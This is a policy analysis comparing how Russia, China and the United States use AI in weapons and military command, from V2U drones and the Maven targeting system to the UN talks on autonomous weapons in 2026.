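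Russia replaced these losses largely by paying people to enlist. Officials claimed that more than 400,000 people signed military contracts in 2024 and again in 2025, many of them in return for large bonuses. Commanders kept sending infantry into attacks with heavy casualties even as the number of drones grew. The losses may have made Russia want more machines, but its leaders have not acted as if soldiers were too scarce to lose in such attacks.

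The United States has had trouble recruiting soldiers even while its population was growing. In 2022 the US Army aimed to recruit 60,000 people and fell about 15,000 short. It missed its target again in 2023, then met its targets for 2024 and 2025. American recruitment depends on pay, health, education and willingness to serve as well as on births. The Third Offset Strategy and Project Maven both began years before the shortfall, and the Pentagon's push for AI accelerated in 2026, after recruiting had recovered.

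A shortage of people can still affect whether a person or software decides to attack, at least near the bottom of the chain of command. Suppose each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes, and an operator needs one minute to check it. He can supervise ten drones and approve every attack. If a shortage of operators means he must supervise 30, they send him three targets a minute and he can check only one. His commander then has to let the software attack the other two without approval, or let them go.

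This pressure is weaker at higher levels of command. An army with too few staff officers might let software draft its plans, but it needs only one person to choose between them. The 7.9 million Chinese people born in 2025 will turn 18 in 2043, and even then the PLA will have enough candidates for that job.

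## What have the three armed forces built and used?

In Ukraine, Russia has probably used drones that choose their own targets. The United States has bombed Iran using software that finds targets and proposes weapons for them, with people giving the orders to strike. China has shown many kinds of uncrewed machines and asked suppliers for a lot of AI, but the PLA has used none of it in a war.

The theories would suggest a different order, since Chinese writers expect the most from AI and Russian ones are more cautious.

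Much of what outsiders know about Russian drones comes from Ukrainian engineers who take wrecks apart. Their work is good evidence about the hardware but weaker evidence about the software. Ukraine also has an interest in drawing attention to the Western chips in the drones. American figures come mostly from the Pentagon and its contractor Palantir. For China, outsiders depend on state media, manufacturers' claims and published requests for bids.

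### Steering to a target or choosing one

News reports often use "autonomous" for two different abilities. With terminal guidance, an operator picks out a target, such as a lorry, on a screen, and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight. With independent target selection, software searches an area and selects what to hit. If a drone with terminal guidance is flying at 30 metres per second when jamming cuts its radio link 500 metres from the lorry, the software has to steer alone for about 17 seconds (500 ÷ 30) towards a target a person has already chosen.

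Most Russian drones with AI seem to have only terminal guidance. The best known is the Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that can circle over an area before diving into a target). According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew choose a target and send its coordinates and picture to the Lancet.

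One operator said in an interview that he can switch on an aid he called "Ira" for the final approach. CSIS connects the name with IRRA, image-analysis software that the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, sells to civilian customers for spotting fires and faults in energy installations. ZALA has credited the Lancet with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the footage looked more like that of a drone that a person had steered to the end.

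The Molniya is cheaper and simpler. Volunteers first built it in garages from foam and plywood, and the state then paid for mass production. The operator locks the drone onto a target, and its camera follows whatever stands out at that spot by contrast and movement. The software cannot tell a tank from a bus, so the operator has to supply all the judgement. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues its attack and the operator can't call it off.

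CSIS reports that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and roughly 400 Lancets in September 2025. At an estimated $50,000 each, the Lancets would have cost $20 million. A Molniya costs from about $300 for the first model to $5,000 for one with better optics and a satellite link. Even at the top price, 2,200 of them would have cost $11 million. The AI in the drones that Russia uses in large numbers is therefore fairly basic, and both drones would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

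### The V2U

The strongest evidence of a weapon selecting its own targets concerns the V2U, a small Russian loitering munition with a warhead of up to 3 kg and a range of 40 to 60 km. Ukraine's military intelligence service says the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Its computer is a Jetson Orin module from the American company Nvidia, mounted on a Chinese board.

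Early V2U drones had only one satellite-navigation module, and probably navigated partly by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the ground. They also carried a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. The modem may have let an operator watch and intervene wherever there was mobile coverage. But the V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other radio link, according to CSIS.

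Nobody can stop such a drone after launch. If it cruises at 60 km/h, it flies alone for 40 minutes to reach a target 40 km away, compared with 17 seconds in the earlier example. The missing radio does not prove that the drone chooses its target, because it could also fly to fixed coordinates and explode there. The software is better evidence, because the V2U reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a freely available program for detecting objects in pictures, which lets it recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. Together, the software and the missing radio make it likely that the drone selects its own targets, and CSIS also calls this likely.

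Reports of how the drones behave are less convincing. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as a group decision by the drones. However, V2Us recovered in June and July still had modems, so an operator may have directed the attack. CSIS also suggests that the drones keep formation by recognising marks painted on each other's wings, but cannot confirm this.

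If the later V2Us do select targets, people make their decisions before launch, when they train the software and choose where to send the drone. There seems to be no public estimate of how many Russia has built. Long War Journal mentions groups of two to about six, and CSIS describes formations of six or seven.

The V2U is also unusual in its autonomy. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argues that drones with machine learning still need an operator to identify a target, or to retrain the software for new conditions. That assessment predates the V2Us without modems, but it probably still holds for most drones at the front. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* points out that Ukraine has highly autonomous attack drones too.

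### Gerans with and without an operator

The Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed drone, can fly more than 1,000 km. Ukraine's air force counted roughly 5,000 Russian long-range drones a month in the second half of 2025, including decoys. Most Gerans fly to coordinates that planners enter before launch, which requires no AI.

In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, Vladyslav Klochkov, a senior Ukrainian officer, says a newer version called the MS001 identifies targets, selects the most valuable and adjusts its course without outside commands. It contains the same type of Nvidia module as the V2U. The module lets the drone process images, but a Geran might use it only to navigate by landmarks when the enemy jams satellite signals. Without a published analysis of the software, Klochkov's description is a claim by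 one side in the war.

Russia has also given other Gerans remote operators. Ukrainian specialists have found cameras and radio modems on some of them, which let an operator far away steer the drone onto a moving train. Russian engineers thus seem to give a drone a radio link where they think the link will survive jamming, and more software where they think it won't.

### Russia's drone units and command software

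In August 2024 the Russian Defence Ministry founded Rubicon, a centre that fights with drones and trains other units to use them. It absorbed experienced volunteer formations and sent its operators to the front as instructors. According to CSIS, Ukrainian units noticed an abrupt change in Russian tactics. Rubicon's crews targeted Ukraine's heavy bomber drones, as well as the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drone teams depend on.

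In December 2024 Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, with Rubicon as its leading formation. The branch officially came into being in 2025 and may have its own academy by 2027. CSIS attributes much of Rubicon's success to its training, so better use of human pilots may have mattered more than autonomy. Training elsewhere is uneven, and some contract soldiers get only three weeks before reaching the front.

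The most useful command software at the front is still Glaz/Groza, which turns a drone operator's click into firing data for the guns. Volunteer schools help it spread by teaching it, but the number of units that have it is not public.

Russia has had much less success with swarms. In 2021 the drone maker Kronshtadt presented the Grom, a large combat drone that would direct up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight. Three years later the company was still showing a revised airframe. CSIS found no sign that Russia had used such a swarm in Ukraine, even though it has been willing to try unfinished weapons there. Kronshtadt also offers Mushtra-E, a system that lets a unit retrain its target-recognition software on its own drone footage. That could help when an enemy changes camouflage, but the company's offer doesn't show that any unit uses the system.

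### Maven and the bombing of Iran

The American system with the best record of use in war is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the 2017 project to label drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how people use it to carry out a strike. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone video, and an analyst checks the label. When a user selects the target, the software ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

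Large language models add the ability to answer questions about documents, search thousands of detections for patterns and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has provided these functions, and the Pentagon has since made agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google to supply models for its classified networks.

Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, a ten-hour task included 18 minutes of analysis. If software did all the collecting, analysts could finish the task 33 times faster and still spend 18 minutes on analysis. Much of Maven's speed could therefore come from automating data collection rather than from rushing decisions, though a commander may respond by asking for 33 times as many targets.

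CSIS quotes an earlier assessment that about 20 people using Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares an exercise with a real war. A video caption on CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury* page describes an artillery brigade using AI in March 2026 to shorten the time from detection to firing, but gives no times.

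The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a much larger test. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, later said they had used Maven in striking 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That is about 340 a day, within the range of 300 to 500 that Al-Monitor (2026) reports for the campaign after its first three weeks. Defence Industry Europe reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the operation, also said AI supported planning and targeting.

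Maven's contribution to this pace is unclear. CSIS says the first day's pace was ten times what was possible before the system existed. But planners had probably prepared many of those targets in advance, and the pace also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. An American official told Bloomberg in February 2024 that Maven had helped find targets in Iraq and Syria, so HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict* is wrong to call the war the first combat use of AI for targeting. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* more plausibly says that the scale and pace of the operations were new.

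Even at this pace, people could have reviewed every target. If each of the thousand strikes needed ten minutes of an officer's attention, seven officers on duty at all times could have reviewed them all in 24 hours (1,000 strikes × 10 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day = 6.9). Stanley says a human always analyses the situation and considers context and legal intent. The Pentagon has not published how long its reviewers spent on each target, so outsiders cannot tell whether approval was careful or a formality.

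Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that one strike on the first day hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. He cites a *New York Times* report that an investigation had found the United States responsible. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard base, and Breaking Defense reports that out-of-date intelligence was to blame. It is not publicly clear whether Maven played a part. An officer working from old data can approve the wrong target with or without AI, and software that moves the data faster does not correct the error.

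Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS used that rate to estimate about 80,000 users a year later. During the war, daily use peaked at around 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. That would be 250,000 tokens for each of 80,000 users, about what one heavy user might get through in a day. Automated agents may account for much of the total, which shows only that the military used the tools a lot.

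In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to give Maven a permanent place in its budget. It has asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 financial year, as part of its joint network, CJADC2. Less is known about AI in other recent American operations. The military reportedly used Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, but it is unclear what the model did. Officials have said little about AI in the 2025 strikes on Yemen and on Iran's nuclear sites.

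### Replicator and the cheap American drones

The Pentagon has moved more slowly with autonomous weapons than with planning software. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. According to press reports at the deadline, the programme had delivered hundreds. The Pentagon then passed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, linked to Special Operations Command.

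The first weapon officials named for Replicator was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition. Its operator watches video from the munition, chooses the target and can call off the attack. In that respect it is closer to the Lancet than to the V2U. The programme also paid for software to coordinate large groups of drones from different makers, but there is no clear public evidence that American forces have used such groups in combat.

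HSToday reports that American forces used LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone modelled on the Shahed, against Iran. Public accounts do not describe it selecting its own targets there. The Air Force is testing two types of uncrewed jet to accompany fighters, and says a person will decide when the uncrewed jets use weapons.

### What China has put on show

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed stealth drones, uncrewed helicopters, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. More machines appeared in December 2026 at the Zhuhai air show, China's largest arms exhibition. *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* (Zhao, 2026) lists full-size versions of the CH-7, a high-altitude combat drone, and the smaller CH-9. The navy showed its WZ-2 uncrewed helicopter in public for the first time, according to *PLA Navy to debut JL-15 trainer aircraft, WZ-2 unmanned helicopter*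 (Global Times, 2026). The arms maker Norinco unveiled a humanoid robot soldier just before the show and had earlier released a machine called Robowolf.

The exhibits prove little beyond the machines' existence. The FH-97A, for example, is a jet drone for air combat and ground attack, which its makers also want to fly alongside crewed stealth fighters. The one in Zhuhai appeared to be full-size and carried air force markings, but UA.News' *China showed the FH-97A drone in Zhuhai, which appears to be full-sized* cautions that the markings do not confirm that it has entered service. Two stealth drones, one of them from the 2025 parade, appeared without official designations. Liang (2026), in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention*, reports guesses about their role that range from a fighter's escort to a practice target.

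The exhibit most relevant to command was Hongshan, a system that connects drones, ground vehicles and boats of different makes. Liang (2026), in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*, says it merges reconnaissance reports, simulates the battle, generates strike plans with AI and assesses the results. The uncrewed machines can also form groups and coordinate on their own. For the show, the manufacturer planned to send commands from Zhuhai to a base 2,600 km away in Inner Mongolia. Liang does not say whether a person approves each strike, and the performance claims come from the manufacturer.

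China has also tested drone swarms. State television reported in January 2026 that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. If each drone found a possible target every ten minutes, the soldier would have three seconds to check each target. He could therefore give the swarm a task and stop the swarm, but he could not review every attack.

The PLA's lack of war experience makes all this difficult to judge. Collin Koh, a security scholar in Singapore, says in AsiaOne's *China to showcase stealth jets, robot soldiers at its biggest air show* (2026) that "integration is the unknown". Other countries have used Chinese-made drones in combat, but mostly as remotely piloted aircraft, so their experience gives little evidence of how well a PLA network would work under jamming. In 2023 ISW warned that heavy reliance on war games and simulation could build mistaken ideas into PLA doctrine.

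### What the PLA has asked suppliers for

Requests for bids offer a less polished view than air shows. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for tools to help find, identify and track targets, especially ships and submarines. Others were for software to forecast political events or help commanders allocate forces. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over more than 200 miles (320 km).

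Most of the projects were small and lasted three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. None was for a major weapon. The documents are no longer online and the researchers do not cite them individually, so others can't easily check the researchers' interpretation. Probasco and colleagues also say that the PLA sees decision support as a way to compensate for weak officers, a motive that PLA authors seldom state in articles on human-machine teaming.

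Over about six months in 2025, the PLA requested tools based on language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in dozens of documents, according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, draft documents and analyse flight paths. These are staff tasks, much like those language models do in Maven. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, reports another request, for a DeepSeek-based system to command a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. It adds that such documents do not allow comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

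There are some signs that the PLA is moving from requesting AI systems to using them. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* concludes that the PLA has likely bought generative AI for intelligence work. Norinco has shown a self-driving support vehicle. Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations* cites Reuters reports that PLA organisations have tested DeepSeek for reconnaissance and decision support. The PLA has also asked for robot dogs that scout in packs, according to Taipei Times (2025). None of these sources gives the number of systems in service or describes a Chinese equivalent of Maven being used in a real campaign.

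### How near this comes to hyperwar

None of the three countries has fought a hyperwar in the strict 2017 sense, in which machines make most decisions across a campaign, too fast for people to follow. The later V2U drone probably has no human in its loop after launch, but that is because of jamming, not speed. It flies for 40 minutes, which would give an operator ample time to decide if the link held. Maven speeds up a whole campaign, but people still choose the targets and order the strikes.

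For decades, machines have made split-second decisions to fire, but only in close defence. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself, and Russian and Chinese ships carry similar guns. The PLA has so far only requested a language model to command unmanned vehicles, but such a model would give machines a broader role, especially if it could also release weapons. The American campaign against Iran already counts as hyperwar under the looser definition Allen gave in 2021, the acceleration of conflict through technology.

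In the table, "unknown" means that there seems to be no reliable public figure.

| System | What the machine does | Where a person decides | Number, and who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet (Russia) | Refines its aim in the final approach | Crew choose the target | About 400 launches in September 2025 (CSIS) |
| Molniya-2 (Russia) | Follows a locked target if the link fails | Operator locks on | About 2,200 launches in September 2025 (CSIS) |
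| V2U without modem (Russia) | Navigates and probably selects targets | Before launch only | Unknown; groups of up to six or seven (CSIS) |
| Geran MS001 (Russia) | Selects targets, according to one Ukrainian officer | Before launch, if he is right | Unknown (Tom's Hardware gives his claim) |
| Glaz/Groza (Russia) | Calculates range, angle and corrections for artillery | Drone operator marks the target; fire direction officer passes on the data | Unknown |
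| FH-97A (China) | Meant for air combat and ground attack | Unknown | Shown at Zhuhai; service unconfirmed (UA.News) |
| Hongshan (China) | Coordinates mixed groups and drafts strike plans | Command centre sends orders; approval of each strike unclear | Exhibition system; number unknown (Liang) |
| DeepSeek-based tools (China) | Translate, analyse and draft; one would command unmanned vehicles | Mostly decision support; unclear for the vehicles | Dozens of requests in six months (Jamestown Foundation) |
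| Maven Smart System (US) | Detects targets, ranks weapons, suggests plans | User checks the target and orders the strike | Over 20,000 users in May 2025, perhaps 80,000 a year later (CSIS) |
| Replicator drones (US) | Vary; the Switchblade 600 helps its operator track a target | Operator chooses the target on the Switchblade | Hundreds by August 2025, according to press reports |
| LUCAS (US) | Flies a one-way attack | Planners choose the target, as far as is known | Used against Iran (HSToday); number unknown |

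## Would Russia and China hand more decisions to machines than the United States?

Public evidence does not support the claim that Russia and China would generally hand more decisions to machines than the United States. Russia has probably gone furthest in delegating decisions to a single weapon, the V2U drone, but American headquarters seem to use AI more in real wars than Russian or Chinese ones do. Chinese theorists have the boldest plans, though outsiders cannot tell how much authority the PLA gives its software. Many Americans expect their rivals to delegate more, and Robert Work warned in 2016 that a competitor might be more willing to do so.

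### Two American sources for the claim

The best-known version of this claim comes from Kania, who wrote in 2017 that the PLA "could prove less adverse" to removing people from the loop if this gave it an advantage. In the same sentence, she said that the PLA recognised the importance of collaboration between people and machines and was probably worried about keeping machines under control. She worked from published Chinese documents, called the subject "relatively opaque" and claimed to have found only initial trends. Her cautious forecast concerns the PLA's attitudes and does not cover what its rules allow.

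The intelligence staff of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command made a stronger claim in *The Operational Environment 2024-2034*, a 2024 forecast of the wars that American soldiers may have to fight. In a passage quoted by Osborn (2024), the staff write that China's leaders worry about corruption in the PLA, especially in the lower ranks, and conclude that these leaders want to replace the individual soldier's decisions with "machine-driven guidance" as far as possible. The US Army, by contrast, treats war as an art and relies on its soldiers' "intuition, improvisation, and adaptation". Osborn sums this up as a Chinese preference for the science of war over the art.

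The passage cites no PLA order or publication, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey of Chinese articles gives its claim little support. Probasco and colleagues do think the PLA hopes AI will make up for weak officers, but through decision-support tools, which leave an officer in charge.

The contrast between art and science is also less sharp in practice. Young Bang, then a senior Army technology official, told Osborn that the Army wants software to speed up the science so that a commander can decide from experience. Many PLA authors describe the division of labour in nearly the same terms. In the Army's 2020 Project Convergence exercise, a program called Firestorm recommended which weapon should fire at each target. Osborn reports that this cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to seconds.

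Osborn also thinks China is trying to copy the American joint network. Even with similar networks, one country's forces could let a captain act on what she saw while the other's made her wait for orders. An observer could not tell from the network alone which rule each country followed.

### Would an army that distrusts its officers prefer machines?

The Army's argument has a plausible mechanism. Suppose a brigade commander has 12 companies, and each needs a new decision every six minutes. If he lets his captains decide, each has six minutes per decision, but if he trusts none of them and decides everything himself, he has only 30 seconds (360 seconds ÷ 12). He will soon want software to work out the answers, and will approve most of them with barely a glance. Distrust of junior officers can therefore lead to machine decisions even if nobody set out to reduce human control, while an army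 that practises mission command has less need of the software.

However, leaders who distrust captains have reasons to distrust software too. A programmer who alters a shared update can misdirect thousands of weapons at once, many more than a corrupt captain can misuse with one company. Software that fires on the wrong ship could also start a war the leadership did not want. Distrust is therefore a good reason to take decisions away from junior officers, but not from senior officers and political leaders.

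This argument should also apply to Russia, which has a centralised command tradition and a serious problem with false reports from the front. Yet speed mattered more than central control, at least for artillery. The most successful Russian command software of the war, Glaz/Groza, let drone crews and junior officers decide more for themselves.

### Who does what in each country

The table compares the three countries by function. The American entries come mainly from published rules and Pentagon statements, and the Russian ones from service regulations and the study of weapons used in Ukraine. The Chinese entries mostly describe what military authors propose, because the PLA has published no equivalent of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

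| Function | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the aim | President and senior commanders; juniors choose the method | Party leadership, then commanders | Senior commanders, who often prescribe the method too |
| Proposes plans | Staff, with software that ranks weapons and suggests actions | Software drafts and tests plans, in most authors' schemes | Staff, with calculations from automated systems |
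| Approves a strike | A user of Maven; for an autonomous weapon, the commander who sends it | People in larger operations; some authors would let AI decide in air and missile defence | Drone crew and fire direction officer for artillery; probably nobody after launch for the later V2U |
| Can stop it | An operator, if the weapon is supervised | A supervisor, according to many authors; actual rules unknown | The operator of most drones while the radio link works; nobody for the later V2U |
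| Answers for errors | Commanders and operators | Unsettled; Liu Kui wants clear rules | The commander, personally |

All three countries keep people in charge of setting the goal. They differ more over who approves a strike and who can stop it. On those decisions, whether Russia and China would hand more to machines than the United States depends on whether the machine is a weapon or a program used in a headquarters.

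### Weapons and headquarters give different answers

For weapons, the claim fits Russia best. If outside analysts are right about the later V2U, Russia has accepted a drone that chooses its own target and can't be called back. Conditions at the front seem to explain this better than the usual account, that authoritarian governments care less about human control. Ukraine is a democracy, but it faces the same jamming and has also built highly autonomous attack drones.

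American policy does not rule out such a weapon either. The main difference is that an American developer would have to put it through the testing and review that Directive 3000.09 requires before it could be used. Russia has published no comparable procedure, and its forces have tried out unfinished weapons in Ukraine. Russia will therefore probably field an autonomous weapon sooner and with less testing, even if both countries would eventually accept the same degree of autonomy.

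Russia is the most cautious of the three about using AI in headquarters. Most Russian theorists give it a supporting role, and the Defence Ministry has struggled to get even conventional software working at the front. Chinese theorists want AI to do much more, up to a hybrid intelligence in which officer and machine decide as one. But the United States has made the most known use of AI in headquarters, mainly because of Maven's part in the bombing of Iran.

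American officers ordered the strikes there, so formally humans made the decisions, though outsiders cannot tell how carefully the officers reviewed each target. In the "order dispatch" scheme of Gao Kai and Chen Liang, the two PLA air-defence officers, software would assign a weapon to each target, a choice Maven leaves to its user, who picks from a ranked list. If the user nearly always picks the top option, the two systems would differ very little.

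### What each government would ban

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Their governments' positions offer another test of the claim, because a country that plans to hand many decisions to machines would be expected to resist limits on doing so.

China says it would support a binding agreement once conditions are ripe, but it would ban very little. In a 2022 working paper for the talks, it gave five characteristics of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

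- It carries enough force to kill.
- No person intervenes at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Analysts usually read the list as cumulative, so that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five. An ordinary anti-personnel mine, which most countries have banned, would be acceptable because it has the first four but does not learn. The later V2U would probably be acceptable too, because its makers seem to train its software before launch. A designer could stay within the Chinese limits by freezing the software or adding an off switch. The fourth condition narrows the ban further, to indiscriminate weapons, which the laws of war already prohibit.

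The same paper describes "acceptable" weapons, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. A V2U without a radio link doesn't meet that condition, so it fits neither China's "acceptable" category nor its "unacceptable" one. The same is true of many of the weapons that armies are most likely to build.

The United States says existing humanitarian law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reports that Washington wants something closer to guidelines than a treaty, and that a senior diplomat thought its position had hardened over the previous six months. Russia, India and Turkey support the American view, and the United States has formally asked at least six governments to back it.

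Russia opposes a new treaty most firmly, so the United States is closer to Russia than to China on the narrow question of legal limits. But an agreement based on China's own definition would barely restrict China, so its position does not make it the most restrained of the three.

### Votes in New York and a summit in Spain

The United States has changed sides in the UN General Assembly since 2023. In that year's committee vote on the first resolution about autonomous weapons, the United States was one of 164 countries in favour, while China abstained, according to nd's *Große Mehrheit gegen Kampfroboter*. The full Assembly adopted the resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. It did not open treaty negotiations because a small group of states led by the United States objected, according to Human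 Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted that year's resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among the six opponents, and China was one of seven countries that abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In October 2026, 163 countries supported a call for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

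These votes are a poor guide to how much a country would delegate to machines, because a government can follow a rule at home and still oppose a UN demand for it. On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly demanded human control over the command systems for nuclear weapons, including any that use AI, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted no. Yet Congress had already put a similar principle into American law, and Russian commanders say that people control their nuclear forces.

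Voluntary agreements have not done much better. In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 countries have since endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The same month, the Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain and did not invite Russia. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's closing statement. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final document but China did not.

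At the third summit on military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and called for clear chains of command. Neither the United States nor China signed. The declaration imposed no legal duties, so a preference for voluntary norms does not by itself explain the American refusal.

### Geneva in September and November 2026

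In early September, a group of experts from nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. American and Russian diplomats had first weakened the text by forcing the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation.

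The Russian-language outlet RTVI, summarizing the same investigation, adds that the two delegations also removed requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation from the text. They made these changes behind closed doors over about 15 hours, with roughly ten lawyers each, and small delegations could not keep up.

According to Human Rights Watch, cited in Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, the experts did keep a statement that complying with the laws of war requires human control and judgement. They did not specify when a person must exercise that judgement, so a commander might do so before launch, as the Pentagon's rules allow.

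The convention's review conference met on 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control. About 100 governments supported regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

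Løvold (2026) describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft still included a request for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer a promise that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and he holds both Russia and the United States responsible.

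Diplomats quoted by The Guardian accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates had looked for wording everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. The same report counts China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. The American delegation said that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week.

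The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the option of a treaty is "still open" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The consensus rule still lets Russia, China or the United States block it.

### How outsiders can get it wrong

Most of what foreigners know about Chinese and Russian thinking comes from journals, whose articles do not set policy. Puranen and Kukkola warn that the debate in Russian military journals does not entirely match how the Defence Ministry prepares for war. Likewise, a Chinese officer who writes in a newspaper about machines replacing commanders is giving his own view unless the leadership adopts his idea.

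The same method would give a misleading picture of the United States. A Chinese analyst could accurately quote Allen, a retired four-star general, and Husain, who predicted in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine that war would involve almost no human decisions. The analyst might conclude that the Americans were about to remove people from the loop, but the Pentagon's policy at the time was much more cautious.

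Chinese and Russian writers also write a lot about American plans. Kania found that careful study of American programmes had influenced the PLA's early thinking about AI. The Chinese forecast of 60 per cent unmanned forces by 2030, for example, was about American forces. A count of Chinese articles that mention autonomous combat would therefore include some that reflect interest in DARPA's work rather than China's own plans.

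Translation also causes confusion. The Chinese word 无人 means "without people" and covers both a drone that a pilot flies by radio and one that flies itself. 自主 can mean "autonomous", but the common procurement phrase 自主可控 means that China makes and controls the technology without depending on foreigners. Translated literally as "autonomous and controllable", the phrase sounds like a promise that robots will obey people. The Russian word управление can refer to commanding an army, steering a missile or managing a warehouse, so a sentence about automating it may not be about a commander's decisions.

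Differences in secrecy distort the comparison too. The Pentagon publishes its directive, and American courts and newspapers have revealed much of its dispute with Anthropic. Russia classifies many of its AI documents, and the PLA's requests for bids have disappeared from the internet. The United States can therefore look more restrained than its rivals because its rules are public, or more reckless because its strikes are better documented. The PLA may have strict rules on human approval that outsiders have never seen, or it may have no such rules. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that even after an attack, public information does not always show how much people were involved.

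Governments have reasons to present their rivals as less careful than themselves. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine gives adversaries' progress as a reason the United States might have to adopt completely autonomous systems. China's defence ministry criticises American use of AI, and Russia presents its own programme as an answer to NATO. These claims can reinforce one another. For example, a PLA author describes an American plan for autonomous swarms, an American analyst reads the article as evidence of Chinese intentions, and an official in Washington cites the analyst when asking for money for more swarms. This can happen even if all three are sincere and none has seen a Chinese swarm.

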